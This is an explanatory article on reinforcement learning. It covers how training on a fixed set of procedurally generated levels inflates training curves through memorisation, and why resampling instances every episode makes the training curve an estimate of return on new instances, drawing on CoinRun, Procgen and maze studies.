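# Resampling problem instances at every episode, and what reinforcement-learning training curves then measure

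## Training curves, problem instances and held-out tests

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions, guided by a numerical reward. Researchers track its progress with a training curve, which plots the reward the program collects as it practises. If the program practises on the same few hundred problems over and over, part of the rise in the curve can come from memorised answers rather than skill. The curve does not show whether the program trained this way or met a new problem every time.

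### Agent, episode, return, curve

The maze task RandomMazes can introduce the vocabulary. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) used it to study how much learners overfit, which means fitting the particulars of their practice problems at the expense of new ones. The learner starts somewhere in a square maze 3 to 25 cells wide. It observes only the 9 × 9 patch of cells around it and can step to any empty neighbouring cell. The attempt ends when the learner reaches the goal, which earns a constant reward, or after 500 steps.

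In the standard terms, set out in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the learner is the agent and the maze is its environment. The agent's policy, π, is the rule that turns observations into actions. In current work, π is nearly always a neural network that outputs a probability for each action, which in the maze is a direction. An episode is one attempt, from the start to the goal or the time limit, and the return is the total reward the agent collects in it. If the reward at the goal is 1, the return is 1 for a solved maze and 0 for an unsolved one, so the average return over many mazes is the fraction solved.

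Murphy's definition of return includes a discount factor γ, which shrinks a reward for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86. Learning algorithms commonly use this discounted sum, but training plots mostly show the undiscounted total, so that is the relevant meaning of "return" when reading them.

Training alternates between playing and adjusting. The agent plays a batch of episodes with its current policy, and the learning algorithm then changes the network's parameters so that actions which led to high return become more probable. Early on, the agent blunders about and mostly runs out of time. The program logs the return of each episode as it finishes, but single returns jump around (in the maze each is 0 or 1), so the usual plot smooths them. If Gᵢ is the return of the i-th episode and the smoothing window holds W episodes, the height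 of the curve after episode n is

(Gₙ₋W₊₁ + … + Gₙ) / W,

with the number of steps taken so far on the horizontal axis. An agent that reached the goal in 62 of its last 100 episodes puts the curve at 0.62. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, describes this running mean of recent episodes as a commonly logged metric. Nothing in the formula records which mazes those episodes took place in.

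### From a seed to an instance

A generator is a program that makes problem instances. The one in RandomMazes uses Kruskal's algorithm, which starts with a grid where walls separate every cell from its neighbours. The algorithm goes through the walls in random order, removes a wall if the cells on its two sides are not yet connected, and stops when every cell can reach every other. The size of the grid is also random, and the designer can randomize other features, such as the position of the goal.

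A computer generates random numbers with a fixed procedure that turns a starting integer, called the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed always gives the same sequence, and therefore the same maze. CoinRun, a platform game that Cobbe and colleagues built alongside the mazes, has 2³² seeds (about 4.3 billion), each of which determines one level.

Generators can vary much more than a layout. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) generate levels for a dungeon game modelled on Zelda by laying out a maze, removing some extra walls, and then placing the player, a key, an exit door and a number of enemies. They estimate that their games have around 10⁸ possible levels on low difficulty and 10²⁴ on high. The second figure is far more than 2³² seeds could produce. Very small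 mazes, by contrast, have so few possible layouts that different seeds will sometimes produce the same one. *Leveraging weights signals* (2025), a study that uses small grid mazes, relies on each seed giving a different version of the environment, but that is a property of a particular generator and not of seeds in general.

The word "seed" has a second use, which often causes confusion. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, Irpan (2018) complains that results vary widely with the random seed, meaning the seed for a whole training run, which sets the network's initial parameters and the agent's random choices. Ten seeds in this sense produce ten separately trained agents, which may all have trained in the same maze.

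### The contextual Markov decision process

The usual mathematical model of a single maze is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the agent's possible positions), a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action, a rule for rewards, and a distribution over starting states. Each such process describes just one of the billions of mazes that a generator makes.

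Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, extended the Markov decision process with a static parameter, the context, which affects both the dynamics and the rewards and which the learner does not observe. Their example was a visitor to a website, whose age, location and device affect what the visitor does next but do not change during the visit. Generated game levels can be modelled the same way, and Murphy introduces the idea with a video game that builds a new level for every episode. This model is still the common one. *DiscoGen* (2026), for example, uses it to define procedural generation, with a small number of configuration variables specifying each level.

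Write c for the context and p(c) for the probability of drawing it. An episode then runs in a fixed order, which *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023) spells out:

1. Draw a context, c ~ p(c). In the maze task c is the seed, and it fixes the walls and the goal.
2. Draw a starting state, s₀ ~ p(s₀ | c).
3. At each step t the policy picks an action aₜ, the environment pays the reward, and the next state follows from sₜ₊₁ ~ P(s | sₜ, aₜ, c).

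The context c stays the same at every step of an episode. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make this a formal requirement: a transition from context c to context c′ has probability zero unless c′ = c, so maze 17 cannot turn into maze 18 halfway through an episode. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, express the same constraint by writing the state as a pair (c, s′), where only s′, here the agent's position, can change during the episode. If there is only one context, the result is an ordinary Markov decision process, with the same maze in every episode.

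The definition leaves open whether the agent observes c and how much of the randomness belongs in c. In RandomMazes, the agent sees only its 9 × 9 patch, not the seed or the full map, so it has to work out where it is from what it has passed. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) instead assumes a fully observable context. As for randomness, if the floor were slippery and one move in ten went astray, a programmer could let the seed determine the slips and count them as part of the context. Kirk and colleagues leave such chance events in the transition rule, on the grounds that nobody controls them outside a simulator.

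### Expected return and the generalisation gap

For a policy π and a single context c, let V(π, c) be the expected return, the average over everything that can still vary once the maze is set. In the running example V(π, c) is the probability that π solves maze c. For a set of contexts C, the expected return is the average of these values, weighted by how often each context comes up:

R(π, C) = Σ p(c) V(π, c) / Σ p(c), with both sums over the contexts c in C.

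The denominator rescales the probabilities so that they add to 1 within the set. When all seeds are equally probable, R(π, C) is the unweighted mean of V over the mazes in C.

Now take two sets, one for practice and one for testing. Kirk and colleagues define the generalisation gap as

gap(π) = R(π, C_train) − R(π, C_test).

An agent that solves 95% of its training mazes and 70% of new ones has a gap of 0.25. The gap is the error a reader makes by assuming that the return on new mazes equals the return on the training mazes.

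A small gap means little without the two returns it is calculated from. An agent that chooses directions at random might reach the goal in 20% of mazes. It has learned nothing about the training mazes, so it does about equally well on any others from the same generator. Its gap is therefore close to zero, though not always exactly zero, because a finite set of mazes can be slightly easier or harder than average. Kirk and colleagues make this point about random policies, and Keshari concludes from a related concern that researchers should report every gap alongside the measured return of a random policy. The gap is also misleading if the two sets differ in difficulty. If an agent is tested only on 3 × 3 mazes, for example, the gap may vanish or go negative, whatever the agent has learned.

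Kirk and colleagues see a use for the gap between training and test return. Suppose agent A scores 0.95 in training and 0.70 on the test, while agent B scores 0.68 and 0.65. Someone choosing a method for a quite different task might prefer B's, because B's training return was closer to its test return. That is a reasonable argument about methods, but A is still better at solving mazes from this generator, and Kirk and colleagues recommend the gap only as a supplement to test return.

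### Reporting results on the training task

In supervised learning, where a program learns from examples with known answers, researchers routinely separate training data from test data. When they train a classifier on labelled photographs, for example, they set some photographs aside and report its accuracy on those. They don't accept accuracy on the training photographs as the result, because a program that had stored each one with its label would score 100%.

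Justesen and colleagues observe that reinforcement-learning researchers commonly report results on the same task the model trained on, and Cobbe and colleagues call this practice customary in the most common benchmarks. Irpan's post repeats a joke that deep reinforcement learning is the one area where it is "socially acceptable to train on the test set." *The generalization challenge*, OpenAI's plain-language account of the CoinRun work, likens the practice to testing on the training set.

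Reporting an agent's return in its training environment made sense for the classical problem, which was to find a good policy for one Markov decision process. If a factory has one maze and the robot will never see another, the return in that maze is the right number to report, and a memorised route is a good solution. Irpan accepts that anyone who only wants to do well in one environment is free to overfit. In the classical setting, generalisation meant coping with unfamiliar states of the same process, which Murphy distinguishes from generalisation across processes. An agent can be good at the first and very bad at the second. A score from one environment is therefore not enough to show a general skill, such as finding the way through mazes.

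Cobbe and colleagues note that the standard remedies for overfitting in supervised learning, such as penalties on large network weights, were less common in deep reinforcement learning. They suggest this is because when the training and test sets are the same, the gap between training and test performance is zero by definition, so the remedies have no visible benefit.

### Two ways of drawing the instances

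With a generator, an experimenter can choose training mazes in two ways. With a fixed instance set, the experimenter picks N seeds before training, say 500, and every episode uses one of those 500 mazes, usually drawn with equal probability. With per-episode resampling, every episode uses a new draw from the full distribution p(c). Over a million episodes, an agent trained on the fixed set sees each maze about 2,000 times, while an agent trained with resampling hardly ever sees the same large maze twice.

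The Procgen benchmark, a suite of 16 games with generated levels, has two protocols. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) trains and tests agents on the full distribution of levels to measure how much practice they need. To measure generalisation, it trains them on a finite set, by default 500 levels, or 200 on the easy setting, and tests them on the full distribution. That distribution includes the training levels, but 500 seeds among billions make no practical difference. Other experimenters keep the training and test levels strictly apart. Keshari, for example, trains on 200 levels and tests on 100 held-out ones, numbered from 1000.

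In both regimes the training curve is a running mean of recent returns, but the mean is taken over different mazes. With a fixed set, the recent episodes all use mazes from C_train, so the curve tracks R(π, C_train), the first term of the gap, and the experimenter needs a separate test to measure the second. With resampling, the mazes are drawn from p(c), and almost every maze is new to the agent. A held-out test also measures returns on unseen mazes, so the training curve might be able to replace it.

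In the CoinRun paper, Cobbe and colleagues thought that the training curve on an endless supply of levels could serve as "a reasonable proxy" for generalisation. They nevertheless recommended training on a fixed set of levels and testing on a separate set, because an agent that learns faster from an endless supply does not necessarily generalise better from a limited one.

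## How a fixed set of instances inflates the training curve

A made-up game shows how far the training curve on a fixed instance set can lie from the return on new instances.

### Four doors

Each instance of the game is a room with four doors. One door hides a reward of 1, the other three hide nothing, and the episode ends when the agent opens a door. Every room has its own background picture and a visible clue, such as a small arrow, that points to the door with the reward. The experimenter picks 500 rooms for training.

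One agent learns to read the arrow and scores 100% on both the 500 training rooms and any others. A second agent ignores the arrow and memorises which door goes with each of the 500 backgrounds. It also scores 100% in training, but in new rooms it doesn't recognise the backgrounds, so it guesses and scores 25%. The second agent's generalisation gap is 0.75 and the first's is 0, but once both have finished learning, their training curves are the same flat line at 1.

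Mixtures are possible too. Suppose an agent can read the arrow in a share k of all rooms, perhaps those where the arrow is large enough, and has memorised the door in the rest of its training rooms. Its training return is still 1. In new rooms its expected return is

k + (1 − k)/4,

which for k = 0.6 is 0.70. A perfect training score is therefore compatible with any test score from 25% to 100%.

The reward does not discourage memorisation. When the agent opens the third door of room 17 and finds the reward, the learning algorithm makes that choice more probable the next time the network receives a similar input. That input contains both the background and the arrow, and within the training set both predict the door perfectly. The network comes to rely on whichever is easier to learn, and a picture that fills the screen may well be easier than a small arrow. To memorise, the network must store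 another pair of background and door for every room the experimenter adds, while the arrow rule is the same for 5 rooms as for 5 million. If every episode brings a new room, no background repeats, so the stored pairs do not help the agent find the reward.

A fixed set also gives the agent plenty of time to memorise. Over 2 million episodes, about as many as the CoinRun agents described below played, an agent with 500 rooms visits each one about 4,000 times. Even if it always guessed, it would open the right door in each room about 1,000 times, and the algorithm would reinforce that choice each time.

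*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) describes the same shortcut in a less artificial task. An agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one, and the levels differ in the number, order and specification of the parts. An overfitted agent might learn that three objects on the line means level 1, and that in level 1 the triangle is the one to reject. The agent identifies the level from the number of objects, as it could from the background picture, and then recalls the answer.

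They measure this kind of overfitting by the mutual information I(Z; L), where Z stands for the features that the policy network computes from an observation and L for the training level. It is zero if the features reveal nothing about which level the agent is in. If they identify one of N equally common levels with certainty, it is ln N, its maximum. Their theorem limits the gap by

gap(π) ≤ √(2D² · I(Z; L) / N),

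where D is large enough that no expected return lies outside the range from −D/2 to D/2.

The four-door memoriser is a counterexample to this inequality. With 500 rooms, I(Z; L) is at most ln 500, about 6.2, and D is 2 because returns lie between 0 and 1. The right-hand side is therefore about 0.32, but the memoriser's gap is 0.75. A bound of this form does hold for the information that the finished policy carries about the training set as a whole. But a policy that stores 500 answers carries so much of this information that the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible gap.

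So I(Z; L) is more useful as a symptom of memorisation than as a limit on the damage. Many agents use one network both to choose actions and to predict future return. Knowing the level helps with the prediction, because future return depends on what is left in that level. When Garcin and colleagues gave the agent separate networks for the two jobs in the Procgen games, the features used to choose actions carried 20% less information about the level, and those used for prediction carried 35% more. Scores rose on both training and test levels.

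### How much an agent can memorise

The four-door memoriser matters only if real networks can store that many answers. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) tested this with a maze task. Agents had to collect objects with positive rewards and avoid objects with negative ones, and the best possible return was 2.1 in every maze. They were trained on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes. Alongside the usual training processes, another process repeatedly fetched the latest network and ran it on a separate set of mazes, without sending anything back to the learning algorithm. This produced a test curve to compare with each training curve.

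The training returns reached the optimum at every set size. On new mazes of the simplest type, the best agents that used a convolutional network (the standard design for images, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture) had these average returns:

| Training mazes | Return on training mazes | Return on new mazes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
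| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

The network's design mattered too. Agents with a plain, fully connected network also scored 2.1 in training on 1,000 mazes, but 1.6 on new ones.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues flipped the sign of each object's reward in the training mazes with probability one half. The maze's seed determined the flips, so they were the same at every visit, but an object's appearance no longer predicted its value. With no general rule to learn, agents could achieve a high training return only by memorising the mazes. The convolutional agents still averaged 2.1 on 10 and on 100 mazes, 2.0 on 1,000, and 1.2 on 10,000, where the networks were evidently running out of capacity. On new mazes with ordinary rewards, all of them averaged below zero.

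Networks that were modest even by 2018 standards could therefore memorise 1,000 mazes. An agent that can memorise a set may not do so, and the same kind of network generalised almost perfectly from 1,000 ordinary mazes. But the training return was close to the maximum whether the network memorised or generalised.

### Why noise is an unreliable remedy

Researchers had worried about memorisation before, mostly in Atari games, where an emulator can replay the same game exactly. Brute, an algorithm that searches for a good sequence of button presses without using the screen image, once beat the best learning method on 45 of 55 Atari games. The usual defence was to add noise. With random starts, the agent begins each episode from a different position. With sticky actions, the environment sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the new one. Either is enough to disrupt a fixed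 sequence of presses.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether random starting positions and sticky actions could prevent overfitting in their mazes, and whether they could detect it. To test prevention, they trained agents with random starts, with a 25% chance of a sticky action at each step, or with both. Test returns improved a little, but the agents still fitted small sets of mazes with random rewards almost perfectly. To test detection, they trained agents without noise and then added it when they replayed the training mazes. Agents that did badly on new mazes still scored high in these replays. Under sticky actions, agents trained on 10 mazes were barely distinguishable from agents trained on 10,000.

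The four-door game shows why, if the agent has to walk a few steps to its door. A slip leaves it one step out of place, but it can still see the background, and the stored pair still gives the right door. A neural network can recover from a small disturbance because it memorises responses to what it observes, rather than a list of actions as Brute does. In the notation of the contextual Markov decision process, sticky actions and random starts change what the average inside V(π, c) covers, but the contexts c still come from the training set.

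The CoinRun experiments suggest the opposite, at least about preventing overfitting. Cobbe and colleagues trained an agent on 500 levels and either replaced some of its actions with random ones or gave it a bonus for keeping its action probabilities spread out. Each change improved performance on new levels more than penalties on large weights, dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), altered images or batch normalisation (rescaling the signals inside the network). The researchers expected the benefit to vary a lot between environments.

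The two results don't really conflict. CoinRun has a general skill to learn, and noise makes an exactly memorised route less dependable, which may favour learning the skill instead. A maze with random rewards has no such skill to learn. Even with noise, finding out whether an agent has overfitted still requires testing it on new levels.

### How large the set has to be

CoinRun was designed to measure how the gap depends on the number of training levels. The character starts at the far left of a level and must reach a single coin at the far right without touching an obstacle. The coin is the only reward, so performance is the percentage of levels solved. Cobbe and colleagues trained eight agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and a ninth on an unbounded supply. They trained each agent for 256 million steps with the learning algorithm proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and repeated the experiment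 five times with new training sets. The ninth agent played about 2 million different levels. Over the same number of episodes, an agent with 100 levels plays each of them about 20,000 times, and one with 16,000 levels plays each about 125 times.

After training, the agents played 10,000 episodes on training levels and 10,000 on new ones. The table gives the percentage of levels solved by a small three-layer convolutional network and by a deeper one.

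| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unbounded | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With the small network, the agent with the best training score does worst on new levels, and ranking all the agents by training score almost exactly reverses their order on new levels. The training score falls by about nine points from the smallest set of levels to the unbounded supply, while the score on new levels rises by 23.

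At 16,000 levels, the small network still has a gap of 1.7 points, while the deeper network's gap is 0.3, which is within the variation between repeats. The number of levels needed to close the gap therefore depends partly on the agent, so a threshold found with one network may not hold for another.

The gap between performance on training instances and new ones also varies between tasks. In RandomMazes, Cobbe and colleagues added a memory component to the deeper network because the agent sees only a small patch of the maze at a time. After training on 1,000 mazes, the agent solved 92% of them and 68% of new ones. They report a sizeable gap even at 20,000 mazes. In their detailed results, the gap is 11.7 percentage points at 16,000 mazes and 5.6 at 32,000, and it disappears only at 128,000. They suspect that the memory component contributes to the gap, and leave open whether a different design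 would generalise better.

Both tasks came from one research group and were simple by design. The Procgen paper extended the experiment to 16 games. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on held-out levels. Agents overfitted strongly to small sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between training and test performance took as many as 10,000 levels. In a few games the gap was small because the agents also did poorly on the training levels.

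### When a larger set raises the training return

In supervised learning, training performance usually falls as the training set grows, because there is more to fit. The small CoinRun network mostly follows that pattern. In many of the Procgen games, however, training return rises with the number of levels once the training set passes a certain size.

The clearest numbers come from CoinRun-Platforms, a harder relative of CoinRun in which the agent searches a larger level for several coins while avoiding monsters. Each coin is worth 1, and collecting all of them adds 9. Cobbe and colleagues trained each agent for 2 billion steps:

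| Training levels | Return on training levels | Return on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| 400 | 12.2 | 5.7 |
| 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| 6,400 | 11.7 | 11.4 |
| 25,600 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| 102,400 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| Unbounded | 16.0 | 15.9 |

The agents trained on 100 and on 102,400 levels are close real counterparts of the two agents in the four-door game. The agent trained on 100 levels has a training return of 14.0 and a return of 2.2 on new levels, while the agent trained on 102,400 levels has a return of 13.8 on both.

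In both papers, Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum. Some generated levels are much easier than others. An agent can learn a skill on the easy ones, such as timing a jump past a monster, and then use it on harder ones that it could not have solved from scratch. This works only if the skill carries over between training levels, and an agent is more likely to learn such skills from a larger set. The dip in the middle of the table fits this account. A hundred levels are few enough to learn one at a time, while 1,600 may be too many for that and still too few to produce skills that work on all levels.

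The explanation is plausible, but neither paper tests it directly, for instance by removing the easy levels to see whether the rise disappears. Some of the rise in the table may also reflect faster learning on larger sets rather than a higher final return, because the CoinRun-Platforms agents had not finished learning after 2 billion steps. With unlimited levels, training levelled off only after about 6 billion steps, at a mean score of 20.

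Training on more instances can also lower the return on familiar ones. Song (2025), in *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize*, trained PPO agents to navigate either one simulated building or four. The agents trained on four did better in buildings they had never seen, but worse on routes they had practised. Song suspects that similar pairs of start and goal require different paths in different buildings, so learning one building interferes with learning another. Going from one building to four is a very small increase, and may correspond to the part of the CoinRun-Platforms table where training return falls. A rise or fall in training return does not show whether an agent generalises or has overfitted.

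### The same levels in the same order

Training on a fixed set of levels still varies their order. In another experiment in the Procgen paper, Cobbe and colleagues fixed the order as well. Every episode began on the same first level, the agent moved to the next level in the sequence each time it completed one, and the episode ended when it failed. The sequence had no last level, but agents rarely got past the twentieth. This is roughly how agents train on Atari games, and on many commercial games with a fixed order of levels.

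Under this arrangement, the agent plays the first level in every episode but reaches the twentieth only in its best ones. The training curve still looks like steady progress, because the return adds up over levels and the agent gets further as training goes on. In most games, the agents became competent at the first several levels. For the test, Cobbe and colleagues changed only the sequence, choosing the levels at random, and found that the agents had learned "almost nothing about the underlying level distribution."

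The result is worse than any in the set-size experiments, probably mostly because the agent encountered only about 20 levels, far fewer than in even the smallest training set in the other Procgen experiments. The fixed sequence is particularly dangerous because nobody chose that number. The supply of levels was nominally endless, but the agent's own failures determined how many it trained on.

### Where a handful of instances is enough

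Some tasks need far fewer than thousands of levels. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) varied the number of training seeds in simple control tasks and tested each agent on 100 other seeds. A seed in these tasks fixes only how an episode begins. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, about ten training seeds were enough for good generalisation. In Thrower, where a simulated arm throws a ball at a randomly placed box, five were enough.

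Small changes to the tasks can change these numbers considerably. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the agent did not overfit when it received four numbers describing the cart and the pole, but it did when it received an image of the same scene. The image contains far more detail that the agent can overfit to. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau also tested another variant of Thrower, with five boxes instead of one, and told the agent which box to aim for. In this variant, the agent overfitted even with 100 seeds. They also built a task in which the agent uncovers an image of a handwritten digit piece by piece until it can name the digit, and they found a gap between training and test performance with 10,000 training images.

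Ten seeds for Acrobot and 128,000 mazes for RandomMazes are thus answers to the same question, but neither is a very useful rule of thumb for other tasks.

In the variant with five boxes, the training curve is misleading in its direction as well as its height. With a single training seed, the agent first learned a simple policy that helped a little on the test seeds. With more training, its test performance dropped while it continued to fit the one case it practised. Zhang and colleagues saw the same thing in a few of the maze agents with small training sets. More often, the test return stops changing. In the Procgen game heist, Keshari found that longer training on 200 levels raised the training return well above that of a random policy but did not change the held-out return.

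### Recent studies with very small sets

Recent studies still produce agents of this kind, sometimes deliberately. *Leveraging weights signals*, the 2025 study with small grid mazes, required agents that differed widely in how well they generalised, so the experimenters trained each agent on a single maze and tested it on 1,000 others. Some did not generalise at all and others did better, although all had the same amount of practice. The experimenters avoided training on several mazes because the scores would then have clustered around the average, with none at zero.

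In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained PPO agents for 30 million steps on four simulated robot tasks, each with one fixed set of physical properties. The training return climbed and then held steady, but the return on 100 test versions of each task stayed well below it. In Hopper, where a one-legged robot learns to hop, agents trained on the fixed version averaged a return of 622 on the test versions, while agents trained on 26 versions with different physics averaged 1,260.

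These figures overstate the effect of memorisation. The test versions multiplied physical properties such as mass and friction by factors from 0.1 to 3, while the fixed training version had the standard values. A robot that has learned to hop at its normal weight may fail at three times that weight even if it has memorised nothing, because the task is harder or requires different movements. In CoinRun and the mazes, by contrast, the training and test instances came from the same distribution, so the gaps there are cleaner evidence of overfitting to the training set.

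## What the curve estimates when every episode brings a new instance

When every episode uses a new room, the four-door memoriser's training curve stays near 25%, its true score. In general, such a curve estimates the agent's return on new instances, provided each instance is drawn independently of what the agent has learned so far.

### One episode as a test

Let πₖ be the policy that plays episode k, and suppose that it doesn't change during the episode. Let h be the history before episode k: the earlier mazes, the agent's actions in them, the network's initial parameters and every update since. Let R(π) be the expected return of a policy π over the full distribution p(c).

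1. The history h determines πₖ.
2. The generator draws the context cₖ from p(c) without regard to h. Whatever happened earlier, maze c comes up with probability p(c).
3. Once the maze is set, the expected return is V(πₖ, c), by definition.
4. Averaging over the mazes gives E[Gₖ | h] = Σ p(c) V(πₖ, c) = R(πₖ), with the sum over all contexts c.

The last equation shows that the expected return of episode k, given the history, equals the average return the same policy would reach in an endless test on new draws. Each training episode is therefore a fair, one-episode test of the policy that plays it. For the agent that can read the arrow in 60% of rooms, the expected return is its true score of 0.70, rather than the 1 it reached on its fixed set.

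A held-out test relies on the same four steps, because the tester picks the mazes without regard to the policy. Training differs only in that the learning algorithm then uses the episode to adjust the network. The return has already been logged by then, and the adjustment affects πₖ₊₁, which is run on a new maze.

Besides repeated mazes, Step 2 rules out matching the difficulty of instances to the agent's current skill. For each CoinRun level, the generator picks one of three difficulty settings with equal probability. Cobbe and colleagues mention that such matching could make training more efficient, but they kept the simpler rule. With matching, the draw would depend on h, and a success rate of 70% would apply only to levels chosen to suit the agent.

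### From one episode to a thousand

A single episode is a fair test but a very noisy one. The running average over W episodes estimates

(R(πₙ₋W₊₁) + … + R(πₙ)) / W,

the average score of the last W policies on new instances. The algorithm keeps updating the network, so this number belongs to a recent stretch of training rather than to one policy.

Let dₖ = Gₖ − R(πₖ) be the luck in episode k. Successive returns are correlated because a good policy usually follows another good one, but dₖ averages zero given any history. Earlier luck therefore doesn't help predict later luck, and the variances add as they would if the dₖ were independent. A return between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, so the standard deviation of the average error over W episodes is at most 1/(2√W), which is 0.016 for W = 1,000 and 0.05 for W = 100.

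There is also a bound on large errors. For returns between 0 and 1, the probability that the running average misses its target by more than ε is at most

2·exp(−2Wε²).

With W = 1,000 and ε = 0.05, the exponent is −5 and the bound is about 1.3%. The bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result for averages of independent quantities. Blum, Kalai and Langford (1999) proved in *Beating the Hold-Out* that it still holds when the learner changes from one test to the next. In their proof, the current predictor can depend on past data in any way, as long as those data are independent of the next example.

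The bound is loose for short windows. With W = 100 and ε = 0.05, it exceeds 1, so it is uninformative. To guarantee an error below 0.01 with 95% confidence, it requires about 18,400 episodes. For returns on another scale, the bound uses ε divided by the width of the range. In a game with returns from 0 to 20, the 1.3% applies to an error of one point.

The bound also applies to a single window chosen in advance. A run of 2 million episodes contains 2,000 separate windows of 1,000, and the bound allows about 27 of them to be off by more than 0.05. Anyone who reports the highest point of the curve is likely to pick a window that is high by chance. Widening the margin to 0.075 covers all 2,000 windows at once with 95% probability. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) develops a more refined remedy for comparing two forecasters. Its margins around their average difference in score hold at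 all times simultaneously, so an observer can check as often as they like.

### The step that fails on a fixed set

With a fixed set of 500 mazes, the program still picks each maze at random, regardless of what the agent does, so steps 1 and 3 still hold. Step 2 fails because the program now draws from only 500 seeds, and the history reveals which ones. After 5,000 episodes, the agent has almost certainly seen them all. Given h, the next maze has zero probability of being one of the other four billion or so. The sum in step 4 then runs over the training set and gives R(πₖ, C_train).

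This is easy to miss, because the experimenter may well have picked the 500 seeds at random from the full distribution. To someone who doesn't know the history, maze cₖ does have distribution p(c). For a policy that existed before the experimenter picked the seeds, such as the untrained network, the average over the 500 mazes is a fair estimate of R(π). It is no longer a fair estimate for the trained policy, because that policy and the next maze both depend on the same 500 seeds.

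The reasoning about luck and window length still applies, with R(π, C_train) in place of R(π). A longer window makes the curve a more precise estimate of the training return but brings it no closer to the return on new mazes. The four-door memoriser, for example, still averages 1 over a million episodes.

### Between 500 instances and four billion

The same derivation applies to a generator that can make only 500 rooms. The curve still estimates the average over the whole distribution, but the agent has trained on all 500 rooms. The curve estimates performance on *unseen* instances only if repeats are also rare.

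How rare they are depends on the number of possible instances, N, and the number of episodes, M. Suppose all N are equally likely. A given instance fails to come up in any of the M episodes with probability (1 − 1/N)^M, so the agent meets N(1 − (1 − 1/N)^M) different instances on average. Each of them has exactly one first encounter. The expected share of episodes that are first encounters is therefore

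N(1 − (1 − 1/N)^M) / M.

The table applies this to 2 million episodes, roughly the length of the CoinRun runs. Repeats become more common as a run goes on, so first encounters make up a smaller share of the final episodes than of the whole run. The last column shows where the curve would end for a memoriser in the four-door rooms. This memoriser remembers every room after one visit and guesses in new ones, so its true score on new rooms is always 0.25.

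| Possible instances | First encounters, whole run | Chance that the last episode is one | Memoriser's curve at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.025% | practically 0 | 1.00 |
| 100,000 | 5% | practically 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 million | 43% | 14% | 0.90 |
| 10 million | 90.6% | 82% | 0.39 |
| 2³² (about 4.3 billion) | 99.98% | 99.95% | 0.25 |

The last column follows from a weighted average. If the agent has already seen a share q of the instances, and scores S on those and U on the rest, the expected return of the next episode is qS + (1 − q)U, so the curve exceeds the score on unseen instances by q(S − U). With a million instances, q reaches 86% by the end of training and the inflation can be severe. With 2³² instances, q stays below 0.05%, and even an agent with perfect recall gains less than a thousandth.

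Cobbe and colleagues note that collisions are unlikely with 2³² seeds. That is true of any particular pair of episodes, but over a long training run some seeds should repeat, though too few to matter. Two million episodes contain about 2 trillion pairs, of which about 466 should share a seed. A test on 10,000 randomly seeded levels should then include about five that the agent met in training, unless the experimenter keeps the training and test seeds separate.

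A high share of repeats does not prove that the curve is inflated. Real networks usually need many visits to memorise an instance, so S can be close to U even when q is 1. With 16,000 CoinRun levels, fewer than 1% of episodes were first encounters, but the deeper network's gap was only 0.3 points. The share of first encounters limits how large the inflation can be, but measuring the inflation itself requires a held-out test.

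The formula also assumes that all instances are equally likely, which is not true of RandomMazes. It draws the side length uniformly from 3 to 25, so at least one maze in 23 has the smallest size, and the agent soon learns every layout of that size. This barely affects the comparison with a held-out test, because test mazes drawn from the same generator include the same small layouts in the same proportion.

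If this reasoning is right, the training and test scores of agents trained on unbounded levels should differ only by chance. In the CoinRun results above, the scores differ by less than one percentage point for both networks, and in CoinRun-Platforms the mean returns differ by about 0.1. In RandomMazes, the agent solved 98.8% of the training sample and 99.4% of the test sample. The test score is higher in two of these four comparisons and lower in the other two.

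### Progressive validation and its relatives

Statisticians developed this kind of evaluation well before anyone trained agents on generated levels. Blum, Kalai and Langford designed one version, progressive validation, for supervised learning with scarce data. The experimenter sets some labelled examples aside, tests the predictor on the first, adds that example to the training data, retrains, and repeats with each remaining example. The share of mistakes estimates the average error of all the predictors tested. Blum and colleagues describe this average as the error of a combined predictor that picks one of them at random for each new case.

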